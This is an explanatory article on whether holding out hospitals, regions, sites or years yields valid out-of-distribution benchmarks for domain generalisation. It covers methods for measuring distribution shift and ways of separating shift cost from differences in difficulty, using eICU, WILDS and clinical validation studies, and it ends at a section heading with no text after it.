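# Do splits by hospital, site or region make valid out-of-distribution benchmarks for domain generalisation?

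## Training on some hospitals or regions and testing on others

Domain generalisation is the machine learning problem of training a model on data from several sources so that it also works on a new source, without using any data from the new source in training. The sources can be hospitals, cameras, countries or years, as long as the task stays the same. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) distinguishes this problem from unsupervised domain adaptation, where the developer has unlabelled data from the new source during training, and from transfer learning, where the developer has labelled data from it.

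Much of the motivation comes from medicine, where a hospital that adopts a risk model often gets one built on other hospitals' patients. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (Londschien, Burger et al., 2025), which uses data on 400,000 patients from nine intensive care databases, starts from the observation that such models often do worse in new hospitals. To learn how much worse, and whether another way of training would help, researchers hold back one real hospital, region or country and test on it. They commonly assume that the data from this site follow a different distribution from the rest. Sometimes that is false, and sometimes the distribution does differ but the difference doesn't affect the model's performance.

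### Predicting death in a fourth region

*The eICU Collaborative Research Database* (Pollard, Johnson and colleagues, 2018) describes a public database of intensive care records from the United States, covering over 200,000 admissions to units that a telehealth programme monitored remotely. In *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021) used records from 30,680 of these patients to train and test a neural network that predicted who would die in hospital. The network used fourteen hourly series of vital signs and test results from the first 48 hours of each stay, plus five fixed items such as weight on admission. They trained it on three regions of the country and tested it on a fourth.

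| Region | Role | Patients | Died in hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midwest | training | 10,985 | 9.43% |
| West | training | 4,527 | 14.42% |
| Northeast | training | 2,495 | 13.19% |
| not recorded | validation | 1,846 | 12.68% |
| South | test | 10,827 | 11.74% |

Zhang and colleagues picked the South because its demographics looked the most distinct. That is a sensible reason, and a typical one.

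Each region here is an *environment* (many papers write "domain"), a source of data that the researcher treats as one probability distribution over inputs X and outcomes Y. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* that an environment can also be a hospital, a period, a study or some intersection of these. *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications* (2023), also on intensive care, gives every hospital e its own distribution P_e(x, y), one of a large set whose future members nobody can describe in advance.

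The *environment label* records which environment a patient came from, here "Midwest" or "West". It is separate from the outcome label, which is death or survival. Zhang and colleagues used patients from eICU hospitals with no recorded region as a validation set, for choosing between versions of a model. An *environment split* holds out whole environments for testing, whereas a random split would put some patients from every region in both the training and test sets.

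### What counts as doing well

Write f for the model and ℓ for a loss function, which measures how wrong a single prediction is. The *risk* of f in environment e is its expected loss there:

R^e(f) = E[ ℓ(f(X^e), Y^e) ]

Ordinary training, or *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), pools the training data and looks for the f with the lowest average loss, without using the environment labels. Each patient counts equally in that average, so the Midwest, with 61 percent of the training patients above, would have more weight than the other two regions together.

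The aim of domain generalisation is low risk in environments that are absent from the training data, and researchers have made this precise in more than one way. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, take the worst case:

R^OOD(f) = max R^e(f), over all e in E_all

where OOD stands for "out of distribution" and E_all contains every environment that could arise, including hypothetical ones. (They mention environments in which someone has switched off the Sun.) Without limits on what may vary, no model can succeed at this, and so every method has to assume that something stays constant from the training environments to the new one. The alternative is an average. One supposes that environments themselves come from a distribution, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call a meta-distribution, and minimises the expected risk over it. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020),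 in *WILDS*, a collection of benchmark datasets, likewise typically aim for low average error on the unseen environments. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) sits in between, with the requirement that a model do well with high probability over environments.

Whether the goal is average or worst-case risk matters for hospitals, because a model that is excellent in 95 hospitals and dangerous in five performs well on average but terribly in the worst case. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that, in practice, researchers state the worst-case goal but measure risk in one unseen environment. Testing only on the South gives a lower bound on the worst-case risk, or an estimate of the average risk from one region.

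Zhang and colleagues report their results as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their ERM model reached 0.879 in the South, which means that about 88% of the time it gives a higher risk to a random southern patient who died than to a random one who survived. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so halving every predicted risk would not change it, although the predictions would then be badly calibrated, meaning that they would no longer match the observed death rates.

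### Covariate, label and concept shift

Butler and colleagues give a clinical example for each of the standard ways in which two environments can differ.

In *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs P(X) changes while P(Y|X), the chance of the outcome given the inputs, stays the same. For example, a developer trains a model on mostly younger patients and a hospital uses it on older ones. An 80-year-old with given readings has the same risk in both groups, but the training data included few such patients.

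In *label shift*, the frequency of the outcome, P(Y), changes, but P(X|Y), the way each outcome shows up in the inputs, does not. For example, a disease may be more common at one hospital than at another but cause the same symptoms at both. The death rates in the table suggest a shift like this. Suppose that in every region some laboratory finding is five times as common among patients who die as among those who survive. By Bayes' rule, a patient with that finding has a 34 percent chance of dying in the Midwest and a 46 percent chance in the West, so a model fitted to the Midwest would understate western risks. Most of these comparisons use AUROC, which can miss this difference. It would be the same in both regions because it compares patients who died with patients who survived, and pure label shift doesn't change the inputs within either group.

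*Concept shift* is a change in P(Y|X) itself. For example, a hospital revises its treatment protocol, and patients with the same readings now have a different prognosis. Butler and colleagues also describe an invented but realistic sepsis model that fails at a second hospital. Reweighting the data, a standard correction, barely helps, because the second hospital uses different monitoring equipment. The same patient produces different numbers there, so the link between the recorded vital signs and sepsis no longer holds. Recalibrating the measurements would have solved the problem.

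These are idealised types. Butler and colleagues think mixtures of them are more common in healthcare than pure cases. There is no reason to expect a split between the South and the Midwest to isolate one type.

### From coloured digits to real hospitals

Much of the research on domain generalisation is about the danger of relying on *spurious features*, which are inputs whose relation to the outcome changes between environments. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of a classifier for cows and camels. Most of the cows in the training photographs stand on grass and most of the camels on sand, so the classifier can do well in training by using the background, but it then fails on a cow at the beach.

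*Environment-aware methods* use the training data's environment labels to avoid this. Some, such as IRM (invariant risk minimisation) and CORAL, push the model towards features that behave alike in all training environments. Group DRO instead focuses training on whichever environment has the highest loss.

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on Colored MNIST, which they made from the MNIST handwritten digits. The task was to tell 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. They flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a model that classified every digit correctly would score 75 percent. Then they coloured each image red or green. The colour agreed with the label 80 percent of the time in one training environment and 90 percent in the other, so it predicted the label better than the digit did. In the test environment it agreed only 10 percent of the time. ERM relied on the colour and got 17.1 percent right in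 the test, against 66.9 percent for IRM.

This test environment was clearly out of distribution, because its makers had built the shift into it. Koh and colleagues value such artificial datasets for controlled experiments but argue that they do not generally reflect the shifts that occur in real use, and that a model robust to one kind of shift may not be robust to another. They cite a method that improved robustness on a standard vision dataset but consistently reduced it on satellite images. Their benchmark, WILDS, therefore consists of ten datasets with splits drawn from real applications, including tissue slides from five hospitals and wildlife photographs from 323 camera traps.

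In Colored MNIST, the relation between colour and label reverses at test time. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, whose DomainBed collection combines two artificial datasets with five more natural ones, remark that in every dataset except Colored MNIST, the environment changes which images appear but probably not how an image should be labelled. The natural datasets may therefore contain mostly covariate shift, whereas IRM became attractive because it succeeded when the relation between a feature and the label changed.

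The maker of an artificial dataset knows what shifts, but someone who splits real data by hospital or region has to assume that the distributions differ between the groups, that the difference harms an ERM model, and that environment-aware methods could reduce the harm. Koh and colleagues required a substantial drop in performance before admitting a dataset, and they left out several real shifts, including some in Amazon and Yelp reviews, where they found only modest drops. Still, splitting along natural borders remains normal practice. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) counts transfer between kitchens as an environment shift because kitchens differ in layout, lighting, objects and the people wearing the cameras. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* goes further than Koh and colleagues' worry about realism, and argues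 that most of the leading benchmarks lack the harmful shifts in spurious features that they are supposed to contain.

### Two uses of a held-out site

People hold out a site for two reasons, and the requirements are quite different.

One reason to test on held-out hospitals or regions is to estimate how well a model will perform where it will be used, which clinical researchers call external validation. Johnson, Pollard and Naumann (2018), in *Generalizability of predictive models for intensive care unit patients*, found that cross-validation across many eICU hospitals (training on some, testing on others, in rotation) gives a reasonable estimate of performance in new hospitals. For this purpose, the test site has to resemble the places where the model will be used, but it does not have to be out of distribution. It is a good result if performance does not drop there.

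Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara (2022), in *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*, did the same kind of study on the same database, using logistic regression and data from the first 24 hours. Demographics, vital signs and laboratory values all differed significantly between regions. But when a model was tested in a region other than its own, the median change in AUROC was -0.001, and the middle half of the results lay between -0.017 and 0.016. AUROC fell more between single hospitals, by a median of 0.018, and models from the hospital with the most stays lost a median of 0.087 elsewhere. Some of the spread between hospitals must be noise, because each model's score at its own hospital came from a tenth of 1,631 stays. Even so, a hospital deciding whether to adopt a model should not rely on the regional figure, which averages over many hospitals.

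The other reason to hold out a site is to compare training methods, and a site is less useful for this if ERM already does well on it. Zhang and colleagues found that ERM did as well in the South as oracle models, which had southern patients in their training data. They concluded that the South was "likely not OOD" and that it would be unfair to judge domain generalisation methods on it. An environment-aware method has little room to improve on ERM there and could do worse, and enforcing invariance more strongly did lower performance. The failure of seven environment-aware methods to beat ERM on this split of real hospital data therefore doesn't show that the methods are worthless.

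The same split is a good way to estimate how a model trained elsewhere in the country would rank southern patients. Conversely, Colored MNIST separates ERM from IRM by 50 percentage points but doesn't help predict how any model will do in a hospital.

Whether researchers can use a real split to compare methods depends on four questions, best taken in this order:

1. Do the distributions differ? Between the eICU regions they do, on Singh and colleagues' tests.
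2. Does the difference itself cost performance? A lower score at a new site may only mean that its patients are harder to predict, for a local model as much as for an imported one.
3. Would data from the test site recover the loss? In the South there was apparently no loss to recover.
4. Can a method without such data do better than ERM? If none does, the methods may be weak, or the training environments may hold no clue as to which features will fail at the test site.

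## When two sites' data differ, and when the difference matters

A database of 200,000 admissions is large enough that even a trivial difference between two hospitals in average age or blood pressure will be statistically significant. Testing one variable at a time can also miss differences in how the variables combine. Measuring how far apart two sites are on all the inputs together is more informative, but none of the standard ways to do this shows whether a model will do worse at the second site.

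### Measuring the distance between two sites

The most direct way to check whether two hospitals' data differ is to train a *site classifier*, a model that predicts which hospital each patient came from using everything in the data except the outcome. If the inputs have the same distribution at both hospitals, no classifier can beat guessing, and the AUC (another name for AUROC) will be about 0.5 on patients outside the classifier's training data. An AUC near 1 means that the classifier can identify the hospital from almost every patient's record. An AUC of 0.5 doesn't prove that the distributions are the same, because a better classifier or more data might still have found a difference.

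The *proxy A-distance* puts the classifier's error on a scale from 0 to 2:

d_A = 2(1 − 2ε)

Here ε is the balanced error, the average of the error rates on the two sites. Guessing gives ε = 0.5 and a distance of 0, and a perfect classifier gives ε = 0 and a distance of 2. Balancing matters when one site is much larger. If 90 percent of the patients come from one hospital, a classifier that always predicts that hospital is right 90 percent of the time, but its balanced error is still 0.5. The measure is a "proxy" because the true A-distance depends on the best classifier of a given type, while in practice the error comes from whichever classifier was trained.

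*Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) needs no classifier. It starts from a kernel k, a function that scores how similar two patients are. A Gaussian kernel, for example, gives 1 for identical patients and nearly 0 for very different ones. Then

MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(x, z)]

where x and x′ are random patients from site P, and z and z′ are random patients from site Q. The formula compares the similarity of patients within each site with their similarity across sites. With a Gaussian kernel it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Simpler kernels can miss things. If x is a single number and k(x, z) = xz, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the two means, so it would be zero for two hospitals with the same average age but a very different spread of ages. To judge whether a value is larger than chance would produce, one shuffles the site labels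 many times and recomputes it. The size of the MMD depends on the kernel, which makes values from different studies hard to compare.

In their usual form, all of these measures compare P(X) and ignore the outcome.

### Two invented pairs of hospitals

Suppose that 90 percent of the patients at hospital A are under 65, and 90 percent of those at hospital B are 65 or over. At both hospitals, 5 percent of the younger patients die and 20 percent of the older ones. A site classifier that assigns younger patients to A and older ones to B is right 90 percent of the time, which gives a proxy A-distance of 1.6. Yet a model that learned the two risks at A gives every patient at B the correct risk for their age group, and no model trained at B could do better from age group alone.

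The model's score can still change between sites. If it has to predict either death or survival, its best option is to predict survival for every patient, which is right for 93.5 percent of patients at A and 81.5 percent at B. A model trained at B would also score 81.5 percent there.

This assumes that the model is well specified (it can represent the true relation between age and death) and has enough training data. Only a tenth of A's patients are 65 or over, so the estimate for them might be poor, and a straight line fitted mostly to younger patients could be badly wrong at 85. Covariate shift can therefore make predictions much less accurate, but how much depends on the model and its training data, and the distance between the sites doesn't account for either.

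Now take two hospitals that record a single marker, which half of the patients have at each:

| Marker | Share of patients, both hospitals | Chance of the outcome at A | Chance of the outcome at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| present | 50% | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| absent | 50% | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The inputs have the same distribution at both sites, so the site classifier's AUC is 0.5 and both the proxy A-distance and the MMD are 0. A model trained at site A predicts the outcome whenever the marker is present. Its predictions are correct for 80 percent of patients at site A but only 20 percent at site B, where reversing every prediction would be more accurate.

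Comparing outcome rates wouldn't help either, because half of the patients have the outcome at each hospital. The difference only appears in how marker and outcome are related. They agree in 80 percent of A's patients and 20 percent of B's, so a site classifier given both can identify the right hospital 80 percent of the time. A logistic regression would need a term for the interaction between marker and outcome, since neither is informative alone. Either way, outcomes must first be collected at the new hospital.

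### Checks on real image splits

A widely used dataset of children's chest X-rays, meant for telling pneumonia from normal lungs, has an official split into training and test images. In *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims*, Vangala, Peddi and colleagues (2026) tested whether the two sets have the same distribution. They used ResNet-50, a standard image network, to extract features from each X-ray, then trained a logistic regression on those features to predict which set the X-ray came from.

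| Comparison | AUC | Proxy A-distance |
|---|---|---|
| Training pool and official test set, all images | 0.697 | – |
| The same, normal images only | 0.898 | 1.226 |
| The same, pneumonia images only | 0.664 | 0.395 |
| Control: all images, set labels shuffled | 0.503 | – |
| Control: two parts of the training pool | 0.542 | 0.117 |

Two controls make the result convincing. With shuffled labels, the classifier performs at chance, so the procedure does not create a spurious difference. When Vangala and colleagues split the training pool themselves, keeping each patient's images on the same side, the classifier could barely tell the two parts apart. The breakdown by diagnosis also rules out label shift alone as the explanation. If the test set differed only in its proportion of pneumonia cases, the classifier would fail to tell the sets apart within each diagnosis, but it does better among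 normal images than overall. The cause remains unknown because the published metadata lack details of how the images were acquired and selected.

A pneumonia detector can still work on the test set despite an AUC of 0.898. Vangala and colleagues fine-tuned eight pretrained networks on the training images, and these reached AUROCs between 0.893 and 0.974 on the test set. The shift had more effect on the choice of threshold, the predicted probability above which an image counts as pneumonia. When they chose the threshold on validation data, balanced accuracy on the test set averaged 0.787. A threshold chosen with the test labels gave 0.870. Using the test labels would raise the score a little even without a shift, but a threshold based only on an assumed share of pneumonia cases, without test labels, reached 0.863. A good part of the loss therefore came from a badly placed threshold.

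They also found a relation between file properties and diagnosis that held in one set but not the other. A classifier that saw only properties such as image dimensions, file size and compression settings predicted the diagnosis with a balanced accuracy of 0.992 within the training pool, but 0.496, which is chance, on the official test set. This resembles the marker above, except that the relation vanished instead of reversing. The experiment doesn't show that any of the image networks used such a shortcut, but a model that does may score well if a researcher pools all the images and splits them at random.

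In *ShadowTransfer*, Mittal, Yeh and Ukkusuri (2026) worked in the opposite direction, first measuring the harm and then looking for the difference that caused it. Their dataset has 4,500 aerial images of Chicago, Miami and Phoenix with human-verified outlines of the shadows. Each city has fixed training, validation and test images, and they also provide diagnostics of how the data in these within-city splits are distributed. The baseline is a model trained on 450 images from one city. They compared it with a model trained on 450 images from the other two cities, testing both on the same 150 test images from the first city.

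At the higher of two image resolutions, the imported models scored 3.5 to 7.8 points lower, depending on network type. The score is mean intersection over union, which is the area where prediction and truth overlap divided by the total area they cover, averaged over shadow and background.

To test whether differences in brightness caused the loss, Mittal and colleagues adjusted each test image so that its distribution of pixel intensities matched that of the training cities. This removed a difference that a site classifier could easily have used. Scores should have risen if brightness had caused the loss, but they fell by another 0.45 points on average, and none of the nine combinations of network and city improved. In a second dataset, with images of Omaha, Jacksonville and San Diego, the same adjustment lowered the score in all 36 cases. The loss there also showed no relation to the difference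 in sun height between test and training images, although three cities are too few to rule one out.

Appearance may still play some part. When they retrained the models with random changes in colour, contrast and lighting, the average gap shrank from 6.04 to 4.11 points. But six of the nine gaps changed by less than the margin set in advance for random variation between training runs.

### Reproducibility and transportability

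Clinical epidemiologists face a related problem in external validation, when they must interpret a model's good performance on another study's patients. *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies* (Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes between *reproducibility*, good performance in new patients from the same population, and *transportability*, good performance in a different but related population. Validating a model at another hospital does not necessarily test transportability, since the patients there may be practically the same as those used to develop the model.

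To find out which of the two a study tests, they use a *membership model*, a logistic regression that predicts whether a patient belongs to the sample used to develop the risk model or the one used to validate it. It is a site classifier whose inputs include the outcome as well as the predictors, so it can detect a change in how common the outcome is and, given the right interaction terms, a reversal like the marker's.

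Their example is a model that predicts deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot in the leg, from seven patient characteristics and a blood test. The last two columns give AUROCs, which clinical papers call c-statistics.

| Sample | Setting | Patients | With a clot | Membership model | Risk model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | primary care | 1,295 | 22% | – | 0.79 |
| Validation 1 | primary care | 791 | 16% | 0.56 | 0.76 |
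| Validation 2 | primary care | 1,028 | 13% | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Validation 3 | secondary care | 1,756 | 23% | 0.68 | 0.85 |

The risk model's discrimination fell only in the validation sample most similar to the development data, and improved somewhat in the two that differed more. Debray and colleagues had expected the improvement because those two samples contained a wider mix of patients, and patients are easier to rank when their risks are far apart. The model was also miscalibrated in the most similar sample, where its predicted risks were systematically too high.

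They use the membership model to interpret performance after the fact, not to forecast it. Adequate results in the first sample show that the model is reproducible, and good results in the other two are evidence that it transports. The same reading applies to a benchmark. If the patients at a held-out hospital can't be distinguished from the training patients, good performance there shows reproducibility rather than transportability.

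*Pitfalls of single-study external validation illustrated with a model predicting functional outcome* applies the method to patients with a type of brain haemorrhage, holding out one group of patients at a time. The membership model scored above 0.70 for every group except Leeds (0.69), and above 0.80 for five groups. The risk model still discriminated satisfactorily. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, a guide to external validation, repeats the advice to quantify how related the samples are, and adds that most validation studies use whatever data are convenient.

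### Dividing a loss between P(X) and P(Y|X)

With outcomes from both sites, one can also ask which kind of shift a loss came from. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, do this by comparing the sites on the kinds of patient that both of them have. Let P be the training site and Q the new one, with input densities p and q, and let R_P(x) and R_Q(x) be the model's expected loss at each site for patients with inputs x. They define a shared distribution S, which is dense where both sites have many patients:

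s(x) ∝ p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

The increase in loss from P to Q is then a sum of three terms:

E_Q[R_Q] − E_P[R_P] = (E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + E_S[R_Q − R_P] + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q])

The middle term holds the mix of patients fixed and changes only the relation between inputs and outcome, so it measures the loss due to the change in P(Y|X). The two outer terms hold that relation fixed and change the mix of patients, so their sum measures the loss due to the change in P(X). The weights for S come from a site classifier. A patient from P gets more weight if the classifier gives a high probability that the patient came from Q, and a patient from Q gets more weight if it gives a high probability for P.

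For the invented hospitals in the age example, S contains equal numbers of younger and older patients. The error rate rises from 6.5 percent at A to 12.5 percent on S and 18.5 percent at B, and the change in P(X) accounts for the whole 12-point increase. In the marker example, S is the same as both sites, and the change in P(Y|X) accounts for the entire 60-point loss.

Liu, Wang and colleagues, in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, applied the method to American census data and to traffic records, in a benchmark called WhyShift. These are some of their results for the census data:

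| Task | Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy lost (points) | Due to P(X) | Due to P(Y given X) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income of $50,000 or more | California | Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 11% | 89% |
| Change of address in the past year | Mississippi | Hawaii | 8.3 | 18% | 82% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska | Louisiana | 16.5 | 38% | 62% |
| Public health insurance | New York, 2010 | New York, 2017 | 6.4 | 87% | 13% |
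| Income of $50,000 or more | California, mostly younger people | California, mostly older people | 11.2 | 100% | 0% |

Liu and colleagues created the shift in the last row artificially by resampling Californians by age, and the decomposition correctly attributes all of the loss to P(X).

They picked these pairs to show a range of patterns, so the full counts are more informative. In twelve settings, they trained a model on one state and tested it on each of 50 others, counting Puerto Rico as a state. Adding up their figures gives a loss of more than five points in 283 of the 600 pairs. Changes in P(Y|X) accounted for over half of the loss in 255 of those 283. In the other 317 pairs, more than half of the total, the loss was five points or less.

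Liu and colleagues suggest that missing variables cause the changes in P(Y|X). California and Puerto Rico have a similar make-up by sex and race in these data, but 41 percent of people in the Californian sample earn $50,000 or more, against 11 percent in Puerto Rico. When Liu and colleagues added how well a person speaks English, which the original dataset did not include, the loss in Puerto Rico shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1. The same variable made no significant difference in South Dakota. So whether a shift counts as a change in P(X) or in P(Y|X) depends on the variables in the dataset as well as on the two places.

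The pattern isn't universal. For models of accident severity trained on Florida data, shifts in P(X) were the main cause of the loss in five of the seven states where performance fell by more than five points. But *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), an expanded version of the study, covers eight datasets and again finds that P(Y|X) shifts are the most common kind. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues) reports the same for 7,650 pairs from three tabular datasets, and the opposite for images. The three papers share two authors, so they are not fully independent.

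The contrast with images makes sense. An annotator usually labels an image from what is visible in it, so the input contains nearly everything that determines the label. A row in a table leaves out much of what determines the label. Intensive care records, for example, omit much that affects survival, which is a reason to expect P(Y|X) to change between hospitals. Liu and colleagues did not test this, and they name medicine as a field still to study.

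A hospital can know where a loss came from without knowing how much of it local data would recover. In the age example, all 12 points are due to P(X), and a model trained at B would recover none of them. The same can happen with P(Y|X). If the marker carried no information at B, so that half the patients had the outcome whether or not they had the marker, the accuracy of the model from A would drop from 80 to 50 percent. The decomposition would assign all 30 points to P(Y|X), but a model trained at B would also be right only half the time.

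## Measuring how much performance a shift costs

Comparing a model's score at a new site with its score at the training site is the simplest way to judge whether the new site harms its performance, but the comparison can mislead if one site is harder than the other. Koh and colleagues illustrate this with their GlobalWheat dataset, where a model must find every wheat head in a photograph of a field. The training photographs come from Europe and the test photographs from North America and Australia. Wheat grows more densely in some regions than in others, and crowded heads are harder to tell apart. A model could therefore score lower in a densely planted region even if all its training photographs came from there.

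### Shift cost and difficulty

Write S(P→Q) for the score at site Q of a model trained at site P. The drop from the training site P to the test site Q is then the sum of two terms:

S(P→P) − S(P→Q) = [S(Q→Q) − S(P→Q)] + [S(P→P) − S(Q→Q)]

The first bracket is the *shift cost*. It compares two models on the same test data, so it measures how much performance site Q loses by using a model trained at P instead of training its own. The second bracket is the difference in difficulty. It compares the models' performance on data from their own sites, so it measures how much harder Q is to predict than P.

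Suppose a model is right for 90 percent of patients at the hospital that developed it. Three other hospitals try it, and each also trains its own model on the same number of patients.

| New hospital | Imported model | Own model | Drop from 90 | Shift cost | Difference in difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 80 | 81 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| D | 80 | 90 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| E | 90 | 97 | 0 | 7 | −7 |

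Performance drops by the same amount at hospitals C and D, but only D has much to gain from local data. Performance doesn't drop at hospital E because its patients are easier to predict, but the imported model still scores 7 points lower there than a model trained on local data.

The training sets need to be the same size. If hospital D's own model were trained on far fewer patients, it might reach only 84 percent, and the loss from the shift would look like 4 points instead of 10. Difficulty also depends on the type of model and the variables in the records. For example, prediction becomes easier at a hospital that starts recording an informative blood test.

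Many clinical comparisons report only the imported model's scores at the two sites. In 2026, *Cohort vs case–control design for transformer-based prediction of asthma exacerbations* reported an average AUROC of 0.701 in the region that supplied the training data and 0.713 in a second region. A performance loss from the shift like hospital E's could still exist, but detecting it would require a model trained in the second region. When the researchers used a case–control design instead of a cohort, AUROC rose to about 0.85 in both regions, a far larger change than the difference between regions.

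Clinical statisticians separate the two terms with two benchmark values for the AUROC at a new site, described in *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*. The first is the AUROC expected there if the model is correct. It is low when the patients all have similar risks, because such patients are hard to rank. If the observed AUROC is below this value, the model's coefficients are wrong for the new site, whatever its mix of patients. The second comes from refitting the model to the new site's patients, so it is a version of S(Q→Q).

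The decomposition by Cai and colleagues uses a single model, so it measures something different from the shift cost. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) also uses a single model, and looks for subgroups in which a change in P(X) or P(Y|X) leads to a large drop in performance. Calculating the shift cost requires a second model, but it shows how much of the lost performance local data would recover.

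### Five in-distribution references

Koh and colleagues set out five ways to obtain the in-distribution reference, the score with which to compare performance on the held-out data.

| Reference | Trained on | Tested on | Extra labelled data from the test sites | Likely error in the shift cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-to-test | test sites | test sites | as much as the whole training set | too low if there is less |
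| Mixed-to-test | both | test sites | enough to replace part of the training set | usually too low |
| Train-to-train | training sites | training sites | none | either way |
| Average | all groups | all groups, compared with the worst | none | usually too high |
| Random split | a random part of all the data | another random part | none, but the shuffle puts some in training | either way |

Only the test-to-test and mixed-to-test comparisons keep the test data fixed, which removes the difference in difficulty. The test-to-test comparison measures the shift cost exactly as defined above. Koh and colleagues did not use it for any of their ten datasets because most of the labelled data were already in the training sets.

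For the mixed-to-test comparison, Koh and colleagues usually replaced some of the training examples with examples from the test sites, which kept the training set the same size. The model then has to fit both distributions, so it may do slightly worse at the test sites than a model trained only on data from those sites. They see an advantage in this, because it checks that one model can do well on both distributions. If it can't, that type of model may be unable to handle the shift.

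Mixed-to-test comparisons can also overstate the performance drop caused by a shift, when training and test examples from the same site are near copies. PovertyMap, another WILDS dataset, involves estimating the wealth of African villages from satellite images, and images of neighbouring villages can overlap. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that a model can gain from memorising such places when it trains and tests in the same countries. They consider this reasonable, since memorisation becomes more useful as labelled data cover more of a country. But some of the measured drop may reflect missing information about particular places rather than about the country.

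Train-to-train is the usual choice because it needs only one model. It is fair when there are many environments and the held-out ones are chosen at random. In iWildCam, for example, Koh and colleagues divided 323 camera traps at random, so the training and test cameras should be about equally difficult. With five hospitals, we can't assume this. Even with the 51 laboratory batches in RxRx1, a dataset of cell images, train-to-train gave 35.9 percent and mixed-to-test gave 39.8 percent, compared with 29.9 percent on the held-out batches. The drop was therefore 6.0 points by train-to-train and 9.9 by mixed-to-test. Koh and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to slightly different proportions of cell types in the two test sets.

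The average reference compares a model's score on its worst group with its overall score. The worst group may score lower because it is harder, and chance also lowers some groups' scores. On Amazon reviews, average accuracy was 71.9 percent, while accuracy for the reviewer at the tenth percentile was 53.8 percent. If all reviewers had been equally difficult, random variation alone would have put the tenth percentile at 65.4 percent, so chance would account for 6.5 points of the 18.1-point gap.

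A random split shuffles all the data regardless of environment, so its test set mixes all sites and has their average difficulty. Koh and colleagues used it only for a dataset of molecules, to stay consistent with an earlier benchmark. They think it understates the performance drop on that dataset, because even after shuffling, many test molecules belong to structural families that are missing from the training set.

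### The drops in WILDS

The table gives the ERM results for the WILDS splits that hold out sites, countries or, in one case, years. All the scores date from 2021.

| Dataset | Held out | Train-to-train | Mixed-to-test | Held-out data | Drop as published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | one hospital | 93.2 | 82.9 | 70.3 | 22.9 (train-to-train) |
| iWildCam | 48 camera traps | 47.0 | – | 31.0 | 16.0 (train-to-train) |
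| GlobalWheat | North America and Australia | 77.1 | 63.3 | 49.6 | 13.7 (mixed-to-test) |
| FMoW | 2016 onwards | 58.3 | 48.6 | 32.3 | 16.3 (mixed-to-test) |
| PovertyMap | four or five countries | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15 (mixed-to-test) |

The scores are not comparable between rows because the datasets use different metrics. Camelyon17 and GlobalWheat use accuracy, and FMoW uses accuracy in the worst region. iWildCam uses macro F1, which gives rare species the same weight as common ones. PovertyMap uses the correlation between predicted and actual wealth in urban or rural areas, whichever correlation is lower.

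In GlobalWheat, the choice of reference makes a large difference. From Europe to the held-out continents, accuracy fell by 27.5 points. When Koh and colleagues replaced some of the European photographs with half of those from the test sessions, accuracy on the other half was 13.7 points higher. So about half of the drop was shift cost, and the rest was a difference in difficulty. The results for single photography sessions vary much more. Here mixed-to-test stands in for a local model, and the drop is from the European score of 77.1:

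| Session | Trained in Europe | Mixed-to-test | Drop | Shift cost | Difference in difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saskatoon, Canada | 77.1 | 78.3 | 0.0 | 1.2 | −1.2 |
| Manhattan, Kansas (third session) | 48.9 | 73.3 | 28.2 | 24.4 | 3.8 |
| Maricopa, Arizona (second session) | 16.0 | 34.7 | 61.1 | 18.7 | 42.4 |

Arizona had by far the largest drop in performance, partly because strong contrast and heads hidden under leaves make its photographs hard even for a model trained on photographs from the same session. The shift itself reduced performance more in Kansas. Each session has only 48 to 100 test photographs here, so small differences mean little.

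In PovertyMap, by contrast, the held-out countries appear slightly easier to predict than the training countries, since the train-to-train drop (0.12) is smaller than the performance lost to the shift (0.15). The results varied by about 0.06 between the five choices of countries, so this difference could well be noise.

FMoW, in which a model identifies the use of land or buildings from satellite images, splits its data by year. The training images come from before 2013 and the test images from 2016 or later, and both sets cover every region. The worst region in the test years was Africa, where accuracy was 32.3 percent, compared with 69.1 percent on African images from the training years. The train-to-train figure of 58.3 percent is also a worst-region score, but it comes mostly from Europe. FMoW therefore provides evidence of a shift over time that lowered accuracy especially sharply in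 one region. It doesn't show how a model performs in a region missing from its training data.

*Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) fine-tunes CLIP, a model pretrained on images and their captions, on FMoW. It reports overall accuracy for the training years but worst-region accuracy for the test years. The difference between the two would include the disparity between regions as well as the effect of time. With the 2021 scores, this calculation would give a drop of 27.4 points instead of 16.3.

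### A closer look at the Camelyon17 hospitals

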